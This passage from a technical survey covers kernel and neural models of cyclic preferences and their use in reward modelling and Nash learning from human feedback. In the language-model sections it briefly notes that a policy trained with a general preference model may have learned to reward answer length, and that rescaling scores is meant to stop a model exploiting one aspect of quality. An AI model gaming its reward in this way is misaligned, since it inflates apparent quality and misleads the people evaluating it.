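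Pahikkala and colleagues tested this on the rock-paper-scissors simulation described earlier. They measured how often the model put two opponents in the wrong order, averaged over 100 repetitions. With K_I and least squares, the error was 49% when players mixed the moves almost evenly (w = 1), 4.1% at w = 10 and 0.14% at w = 100. They also tried a loss that penalises errors in the difference q(v,x) − q(v,y), since only these differences affect the list, but the results were similar.

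They compared K_I with the product kernel k(x,x′)k(y,y′), but not with a utility model. K_I had the lower error in eight of nine comparisons, and they conclude that building in skew-symmetry helps. That can't explain the result for plain least squares, because the training set contained every game in both orders, and by their own theorem the two kernels then make the same predictions. The small gap at w = 10, 4.15% against 4.17%, must come from numerical error or chance.

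The paper's other tasks are to rank documents by topic, bacteria by species and enzymes by function. K_I is unsuitable for these because similarity is symmetric, so Pahikkala and colleagues used the product kernel and its symmetric version. The loss based on differences was more useful here. On documents from newsgroups that were not in the training data, it reduced the error from 37% to 26% in one test and from 40% to 29% in another.

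Waegeman and colleagues simulated 400 competing species and used K_I to predict the probability that one species dominates another. Each species has ten traits, such as resistance to disease, with random values between 0 and 1. The probability is the share of traits on which the first species scores higher, a rule that can produce cycles. After training on 1,200 pairs, K_I had a mean squared error of 0.0107 on new species, compared with 0.0108 for the product kernel and 0.0280 for a constant guess.

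A utility model might have done just as well. One such model predicts 1/2 plus the average difference between the two species' traits, so its utility is the average trait. The expected squared error is 1/12 for each trait, and averaging over ten independent traits divides this by ten, giving 1/120, or about 0.0083. This figure may not be exactly comparable with the reported ones, since the same calculation gives 0.025 for the constant guess instead of the reported 0.028. But a relation that allows cycles can still depend mostly on overall strength.

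### Groups of items that people can compare

Suppose a shop sells laptops and tents. Its customers may agree on which laptops are better and which tents are better, but a choice between a laptop and a tent reveals nothing about either. Chau and colleagues would call the laptops and the tents two clusters of comparable items. They point out that shops often infer preferences from search histories, which can mix products from different categories.

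Their method starts from the form q(x,y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φᵢ(x) φⱼ(y). We can treat W as an operator that turns one function in the base kernel's RKHS into another, defined by

⟨k(·,x), W k(·,y)⟩ = q(x,y).

The rank of W is the number of independent functions needed to build q. A utility model needs two, u and the constant function e = 1, because q(x,y) = u(x)e(y) − e(x)u(y).

Now suppose there are L groups. Let e_l be 1 for items in group l and 0 for all others, and let u_l be the group's utility function, set to zero outside the group. Then

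q(x,y) = Σ_l [u_l(x)e_l(y) − e_l(x)u_l(y)].

If x and y are in the same group, this is the difference between their utilities. If they are in different groups, every term is zero and the model predicts 50%. Each group contributes two functions, so the rank is 2L if the utility varies within every group.

To find the groups, Chau and colleagues fit a Gaussian process with K_I and put its predictions for all pairs into a matrix. They then compute the matrix's 2L leading singular vectors, the directions that account for most of it. These vectors give each item 2L coordinates, which the K-means algorithm uses to sort the items into clusters so that each item is close to the centre of its cluster.

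For example, let three laptops have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and let three tents have utilities 4, 2 and 0. The matrix has one block for the laptops, one block for the tents, and zeros elsewhere. Its non-zero singular values are 4.9, 4.9, 2.4 and 2.4. The first two singular vectors are zero for every laptop and the other two are zero for every tent, so the coordinates separate the laptops from the tents.

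A utility model cannot find these groups, because its matrix has rank at most 2 whatever the data. One of its two singular vectors is constant and the other contains the utilities minus their average, so clustering would group good laptops with good tents. Another common approach puts items in the same cluster if they beat and lose to the same opponents. This would separate the best laptop from the worst, which have opposite records, even though people can easily compare them.

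The rank alone is not enough to determine whether a ranking exists, since the three items placed 120 degrees apart in an earlier example form a cycle and their matrix also has rank 2. For a ranking, Chau and colleagues also require one of the two leading functions to be constant. *Improved theoretical guarantee for rank aggregation via spectral method* (2023) uses this special case to recover a ranking from noisy comparisons, taking the scores from the leading eigenvector. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that, in general, a skew-symmetric matrix has an even rank 2d and splits into d paired terms. That paper and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use sums of such terms to model preferences between language models' answers.

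Chau and colleagues tested their clustering method only on simulated data, with 30 items in two or three groups. A utility function decided comparisons within a group, and a coin toss decided comparisons between groups. They compared three ways to find the groups:

- clustering the singular vectors of the matrix predicted with K_I
- clustering the singular vectors of the observed results directly
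- first removing pairs that an earlier method judged incomparable, then clustering the singular vectors of the remaining results

On average, the method with K_I put the most items in the right group. When most pairs had been compared, it did no better than using the observed results directly, because there were few missing results to predict. The third method did poorly throughout, because it removes pairs on the assumption that there is a single overall ranking.

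Using the observed results directly doesn't assume a utility function either, so the advantage of K_I on sparse data comes from the items' features. The features may have made the task easy. Chau and colleagues describe the setup as similar to their other simulation, where the average of each of the five features differs by one standard deviation between neighbouring groups. With two such groups, a rule that knew the averages could place 87% of the items correctly without seeing any comparisons. Clustering the features alone would have been a useful test of this.

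### Explaining a prediction

A buyer or a coach may want to know which features led a model to predict a win. Hu and colleagues developed Pref-SHAP to identify these features for models with K_I. It uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. In machine learning, the players are the features and the gain is the prediction.

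Let v(S) be the prediction when we know only the features in the set S. If we reveal the features one at a time in random order, the Shapley value of feature j is the average change in the prediction when we reveal j. With d features, this is

sⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. For comparisons, Hu and colleagues define

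v(S) = E[q(X,Y) | X_S = x_S, Y_S = y_S].

Here X and Y are random items that match x and y on the features in S. A feature outside S is therefore unknown for both items. With no features known, v is zero because q is skew-symmetric, so the Shapley values add up to q(x,y). Swapping x and y flips the sign of every Shapley value.

For example, let q(x,y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, with x = (3,1) and y = (1,2), and suppose that the features are independent and each average 1. Then q(x,y) = 5. Knowing only the first feature gives v = 3·1 − 1·1 = 2, and knowing only the second gives v = 1·2 − 1·1 = 1. The first feature adds 2 if we reveal it first and 5 − 1 = 4 if we reveal it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The second feature gets the remaining 2.

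#### Why both items must lose the feature together

The usual method would join x and y into one vector of 2d features and give each feature its own Shapley value. Suppose two laptops both have a speed of 3, the average speed is 1, and q includes the difference in speed. The usual method gives +2 to the first laptop's speed and −2 to the second's, although speed makes no difference to this comparison. Pref-SHAP gives speed a value of 0. Joining the vectors also increases the number of sets S to consider, from 1,024 to over a million with ten features per item.

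When Hu and colleagues tried the usual method on simulated data, the same feature had very different average values in the first and second item, although the order of the items was arbitrary. If q is exactly skew-symmetric, swapping the items swaps the feature's two values and flips their signs, so over many matches they should be about equally large. Estimation error or the choice of matches probably contributed to the difference. Averaging the two values still ranked the features in the wrong order.

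#### Computing the values

Computing v(S) could require a separate model of the unknown features for every set S. K_I avoids this because X and Y are independent, so the expected value of the kernel has the same form as the kernel, with each k(xᵢ,x) replaced by its expected value given the features in S. Kernel regression can estimate these expected values. This works if the base kernel is a product of one kernel per feature, as the squared exponential is.

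The expectation accounts for correlations between features. If fast laptops tend to be expensive, knowing the speed also changes the expected price, so speed can receive credit even if the model uses only price. Researchers disagree about whether this is desirable. The alternative is to draw the unknown features independently of the known ones, and Hu and colleagues say their method can do this too.

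With a utility model, one can explain each item's utility separately and subtract one explanation from the other, so a feature of x has the same value against every opponent. With K_I, that value can depend on the opponent.

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses Shapley values to estimate which criteria matter most to reviewers of scientific papers. It defines v(S) by how accurately the criteria in S predict a paper's overall score, so each criterion gets one value for the whole dataset rather than one for each comparison.

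#### What the explanations found

Hu and colleagues first explained the matches in their three-group simulation. For matches between groups A and B, Pref-SHAP identified the deciding feature, but the explanation of the utility model did not. Across all matches, Pref-SHAP ranked highest the feature that decides matches within a group. This is also correct, because a third of all matches are within a group and only two ninths are between any given pair of groups.

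In Pokémon battles, Pref-SHAP identified both type and speed as important, while the explanation of the utility model identified only type. Hu and colleagues connect the role of speed to a known strategy of knocking out the opponent before it can strike. But a utility function can easily represent an advantage for faster Pokémon, so the utility assumption alone doesn't explain why speed was missing from that model's explanation. Matches among four types are better evidence for K_I. Fire and water were the only pair in which one type had an advantage over the other, and Pref-SHAP ranked these two types as the most important, while the utility model's explanation did not.

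Hu and colleagues applied Pref-SHAP to the chameleon fights and found that having a longer jaw than its opponent lowers a chameleon's predicted chance of winning. They call this a previously undiscovered mechanism and report that it appeared in all six data splits they tried. But these splits reuse most of the same 106 contests, so their agreement adds little evidence. Shapley values also describe the model, so they cannot show that a long jaw causes a chameleon to lose.

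Pref-SHAP can also explain the role of context. It keeps both items fixed and treats some context features, such as the surface of a tennis court, as unknown. The values add up to the difference between the prediction in this context and the average prediction over all contexts. This does not require K_I, since a utility model can also include context.

In professional tennis, the model favoured players who were older, taller and heavier than their opponents and had turned professional earlier. Court surface and playing indoors showed no clear pattern across all matches. When Hu and colleagues looked only at Novak Djokovic's losses, the explanations suggested that he was weaker on clay, indoors and against shorter players. This evidence is weak because the model was only slightly better than guessing and the researchers did not show the same analysis for his wins.

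They also analysed clicks on a fashion website, treating each item a visitor clicked as preferred to those the visitor only viewed. Cosmetics and basic jerseys attracted the most clicks. The AUC was 0.66 with K_I and 0.65 with the utility model, so a single utility function, which is easier to explain, worked almost as well.

### The same kernel in quantum physics

The wave function of two electrons changes sign when the electrons swap places, just as q does when two items swap places. *Symmetric and antisymmetric kernels for machine learning problems* (Klus, Gelß and colleagues, 2021) constructs kernels with this property for any number of particles. Each kernel sums the base kernel over every reordering of the particles, with a minus sign for those that take an odd number of swaps. For two particles and a squared-exponential kernel, the result is K_I divided by 2. For n particles, it is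 the determinant of an n × n matrix of base-kernel values, divided by n!.

Klus and colleagues used these kernels to solve the Schrödinger equation for simple systems, and report that building in the symmetry greatly reduces the training data needed. An item always ties with itself, which corresponds to the Pauli exclusion principle that two electrons cannot be in the same state. K_T would not work here because the wave function of electrons bound to an atom must fade to zero when either electron moves far away, and a utility difference cannot do this unless it is zero everywhere, as explained earlier.

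## How does the same form appear in language-model training?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use comparisons to train language models to give answers that people like. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people or another model to pick the better one, and fit a reward model, a network that assigns a number r(p,y) to each response y to a prompt p. The reward model usually follows Bradley–Terry, so y beats y′ with probability σ(r(p,y) − r(p,y′)), where σ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model to raise the average reward of its responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

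For any one prompt, r is a utility function, so it cannot represent a preference cycle. Each prompt can have its own ranking because the prompt acts as context, as in a model that multiplies K_T by a kernel on contexts.

### A vector instead of a reward

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the reward with a vector. Their network reads the prompt and a response and outputs k pairs of coordinates, (a₁,b₁) to (a_k,b_k). The score of y against y′ is

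q(y,y′) = Σ_l λ_l [a_l(y) b_l(y′) − b_l(y) a_l(y′)],

where the network computes the weights λ_l ≥ 0 from the prompt. The logistic function turns q into a probability. In matrix form, each pair of coordinates has its own skew-symmetric block [0, −1; 1, 0], and the blocks are the same for every prompt and response. Zhang and colleagues call this the General Preference embedding Model (GPM).

This is the same bilinear form that underlies the intransitive kernel, q(x,y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φᵢ(x) φⱼ(y). The kernel method takes the features φ from the base kernel and learns W, whereas GPM fixes W and learns φ. Fixing W loses no generality, because any skew-symmetric matrix splits into such paired terms, as noted earlier, and the network can learn the coordinates.

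One block with a = r and b = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. However, Zhang and colleagues scale every vector to length 1. With one block, q is then λ times the sine of the angle from y to y′, and these scores don't add up as utility differences do. For vectors at 0, 30 and 60 degrees and λ = 1, the score is 0.5 between neighbours but 0.87 between the outer two, rather than 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

A network that reads both responses together can also represent cycles, but it needs a separate run for every pair, and its output can change with the order of the responses. For 16 responses, GPM needs 16 runs, while this network needs 120, or 240 to cover both orders.

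Chen and Joachims had already used learned vectors in their blade-chest model of 2016. Each player has a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defence, and

q(x,y) = blade(x)·chest(y) − blade(y)·chest(x).

Duan, Li and colleagues (2017) show in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* that this is a bilinear form with a fixed skew-symmetric matrix. If a_l is a blade coordinate and b_l a chest coordinate, it is GPM's formula with every λ_l equal to 1. But this version learns a separate pair of vectors for each player, so it cannot predict how a new player will do, whereas GPM computes the vectors from the text of any response.

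On five real datasets about food, jokes, elections and a video game, Duan and colleagues found that blade-chest was at most 0.1 percentage points more accurate than Bradley–Terry. Among 100 kinds of sushi, with about five comparisons per pair, they report that 27% of groups of three formed cycles, which is close to what coin tosses would produce. They found no cycles among ten kinds of sushi with over 2,000 comparisons per pair.

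### What the vectors can represent

Zhang and colleagues prove that suitable vectors can reproduce any skew-symmetric table T of scores among n responses. Give every response n pairs of coordinates, one for each response l. For response i, let a_l be 1 if l = i and 0 otherwise, and let b_l be ½T_li. With every λ_l equal to 1, the score of i against j is then

b_i(j) − b_j(i) = ½T_ij − ½T_ji = T_ij.

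K_I has the same property on a finite set of items if the matrix of base-kernel values is invertible. But this proof uses as many blocks as there are responses, and the models that Zhang and colleagues train have only one to four blocks. One block can represent a cycle of three responses, but not a fourth response that beats all three, because a response beats only those whose vectors lie within 180 degrees counterclockwise of its own, and the vectors of a cycle never fit within a half-circle. Two blocks are enough for any four responses.

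Learning the features makes it possible to work with text, which has no obvious base kernel, but it takes a lot of data and computation. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 80,000 comparisons and started from language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, which already contain much of the information about which texts are similar.

GPM loses some advantages of kernels. With a fixed base kernel, least squares only requires solving a linear system, and logistic regression has a single best solution. GPM has no closed-form fit, and its loss is not convex, so the result can depend on where training starts. It also outputs a single q with no measure of uncertainty. A Gaussian process with K_I and a squared-exponential base predicts about 50% for items unlike any in the training data. In GPM, every vector has length 1, so the score has no tendency to shrink towards zero for an unfamiliar response.

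### Tests on cyclic data and standard benchmarks

To test GPM on cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on honesty. The search produced four datasets with 216 to 363 examples each.

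GPM predicted 100% of the held-out comparisons in all four, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. Three of the four Bradley–Terry results, at about 62%, are close to the two thirds that a ranking can get right in a cycle, although Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry results as random guessing. The experiment confirms that GPM can learn cycles, but it doesn't show how common cycles are, because no judge expressed these preferences.

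RewardBench is a standard test of reward models on chat, difficult chat prompts, safety and reasoning. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Starting model | Bradley–Terry | GPM, 1 block | 2 blocks | 3 blocks | 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 74.9% | 80.3% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 91.9% | 91.9% |

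GPM scores higher in every column, but cycles are unlikely to be the reason. Each RewardBench question is a choice between two responses to a prompt, so a utility function could answer all of them correctly. Most of the smaller model's gain comes with the first block, which adds a single coordinate per response. The gain also remains when Zhang and colleagues remove both the weights λ_l and the scaling to length 1; one block then reaches 81.0% accuracy. One possible cause is that GPM's loss multiplies the scores by ten, while the Bradley–Terry loss they give does not, which can change how quickly and how well a network learns.

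### What should a model aim for when preferences are cyclic?

A language model draws its responses from a probability distribution, so it can aim for a lottery instead of a single best response. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, does this by having two models compete to give the preferred response. If π and π′ are their distributions, the target is the π that achieves

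max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution is the maximal lottery computed from win probabilities.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) argue for this target in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They assume that every person ranks all the responses, and say that the group prefers y to y′ if a majority does. If there are no ties, some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. The same is true of a single person's choices.

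Liu and colleagues then show that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In the simplest case, three people rank the responses at random, and any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Among n responses, there are n/3 triples that don't overlap, and their results are independent, so the probability of no cycle is at most (17/18)^(n/3). This is 15% for 99 responses and 0.3% for 300. They prove that the probability of no cycle also falls exponentially for larger groups, and when some responses are more popular than others.

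This is weaker evidence against reward models than it seems, because it shows only that at least one cycle is likely. Cycles can still be uncommon. With three people, the expected share of response triples that are cyclic is 1/18, however many responses there are.

Their model of popularity also has a utility function built in. Each response has a weight λᵢ, and a person fills the ranking from the top, drawing each of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. A randomly chosen person then ranks i above j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λᵢ. If the weights differ, the cycles come from asking a small group of people and disappear as the group grows.

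A Bradley–Terry reward can also conflict with majority preference when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two people rank three responses y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, and three people rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. A majority prefers y₃ to either other response, but the fitted reward is highest for y₁, which has the better average rank. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF would always output y₁ and Nash learning would always output y₃. y₃ is not obviously the better choice, because two of the five people rank it last and nobody ranks y₁ last.

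The Nash target is a maximal lottery, so it puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner if there is one. Liu and colleagues prove that it otherwise spreads its probability over at least three responses. With a fixed number of people, a Condorcet winner becomes rare as responses are added. For three people, the probability of having one falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses.

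They conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences. But the Nash policy mixes responses because preferences form cycles, not simply because people disagree. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the Nash policy always gives that response, whatever the other 49% prefer.

### Training with a general preference model

Zhang and colleagues used GPM to train a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response gets an average score, q, against the whole set. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. They prove that the average of the successive models approaches a maximal lottery, computed from q rather than win probabilities. In the experiments, they ran three rounds and evaluated the latest model instead of the average, so the theorem does not directly cover what they tested.

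On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. After three rounds of training with 8-billion-parameter preference models, the win rate was 41.5% with GPM and 38.6% with a Bradley–Terry reward. But the answers from the model trained with GPM were 65% longer, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. After correction for length, the win rate was lower with GPM, at 39.0% against 40.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may be better at recognising the value of comprehensive answers, but it may also have learned to reward length.

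*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* changes how training uses the scores. The language model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a GPM with three blocks compares them. For each block, the method averages each response's scores against the other seven and rescales the averages to mean 0 and variance 1. It then adds each response's three results, weighted by λ_l, and makes responses with a positive total more likely. The rescaling is meant to stop the model from exploiting one aspect of quality, such as length, at the expense of the rest.

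A monitor also tracks each block's share of the variation in scores. If these shares move too far from their initial values, the monitor reduces the weight of blocks whose share has grown and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

The table compares this method with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a Bradley–Terry reward. Both start from the same language model and use 8-billion-parameter preference models.

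| Benchmark | GRPO with Bradley–Terry | General preference method |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected | 40.5% | 48.3% |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 8.33 |
| WildBench score | 35.4 | 38.0 |

The answers were also 15% shorter than with GRPO, so length does not explain these gains.

Cycles probably don't explain the gains either. With a single block, the length-corrected win rate was 44.2%, only 2.3 points above GRPO, even though one block can represent a cycle. Most of the gain came from going from one block to three. Rescaling all the blocks together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about 4 points, and turning off the monitor lowered it by 3.7 points after three passes through the data and 8.7 after five. Averaging also removes much of the cyclic information. If three responses beat each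 other in a circle by equal margins, each has an average score of zero and training favours none of them.

It is also unclear what each block stands for. The paper associates the three blocks with contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity. But if two blocks have equal weights, the comparisons alone do not determine them, because one can mix their coordinates without changing any predicted preference. Mixing them would still change the rescaled scores, and therefore the training.

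### How often are judges of text cyclic?

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier studies of language models as judges found that cycles are common, that their frequency varies between models and tasks, and that weaker judges produce more of them. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for two OpenAI models. For each of four trios of models, the judges compared the three models' answers to each AlpacaEval instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences broke transitivity on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 20.9% to 22.9%, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses.

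Much of this comes from position bias, the tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. Xu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order still changed at least one of the three preferences on over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo also had some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference. Its rate of cycles was highest when the three models were about equally good, as one would expect if many cycles come from close decisions.

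Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but led to more cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more cycles with reasoning, even though accuracy improved. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, allowing ties also led to more cycles, whereas people seem to become more consistent when they may decline to choose.

The cycles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences contained no cycles in any of the 1,140 trios formed from 20 models. But they did not fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. Two models tied with each other, yet one beat a third model 72% of the time and the other beat it 68% of the time, where Bradley–Terry predicts equal rates. Xu and colleagues responded to cycles by collecting more comparisons and keeping the utility function. They recommend comparing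 every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results, which raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 95.0% to 96.4%. *ELSPR* (2025) goes further and treats cycles as errors to remove from the data used to train judges.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that the inconsistencies have a structure worth modelling. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings. Violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than a single utility function with independent noise would produce, even with the order and wording held fixed. Some violations were cycles. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete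 over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues' explanation is a mixture of rankings, like the one Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people. In most cases, a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single one. For human answers to the moral dilemmas, the largest component (59% weight) favors protecting children and pregnant women, and another (26%) favors protecting doctors and executives. On factual questions, the components reflect confusion rather than values. For one language model, Denver ranked third among 50 US cities by population in some components and 41st in another. Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture with a skew-symmetric model such as GPM, so we don't know which predicts better.

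The measured violation rates limit how much accuracy a more general model can gain. If all of GPT-4-Turbo's violations were stable cycles, the best utility function would get one pair in each cycle wrong, or about 1.3% to 2.8% of pairs in these trios. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports a violation rate of 2.0% for GPT-4o's labels on Nectar, another dataset of responses, which corresponds to 0.7% of pairs. The real gain would be smaller, because no model can predict cycles that come from random errors, and there is no reason to learn those that come from position bias.

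For judges like these, cycles alone do not justify replacing the reward model with a general preference model. People's comparisons of responses may contain more or fewer cycles than those of AI judges. If people's cycles come from pooling groups with different values, as the moral dilemmas suggest, a reward model that also takes the judge's group as an input could represent each group's ranking.
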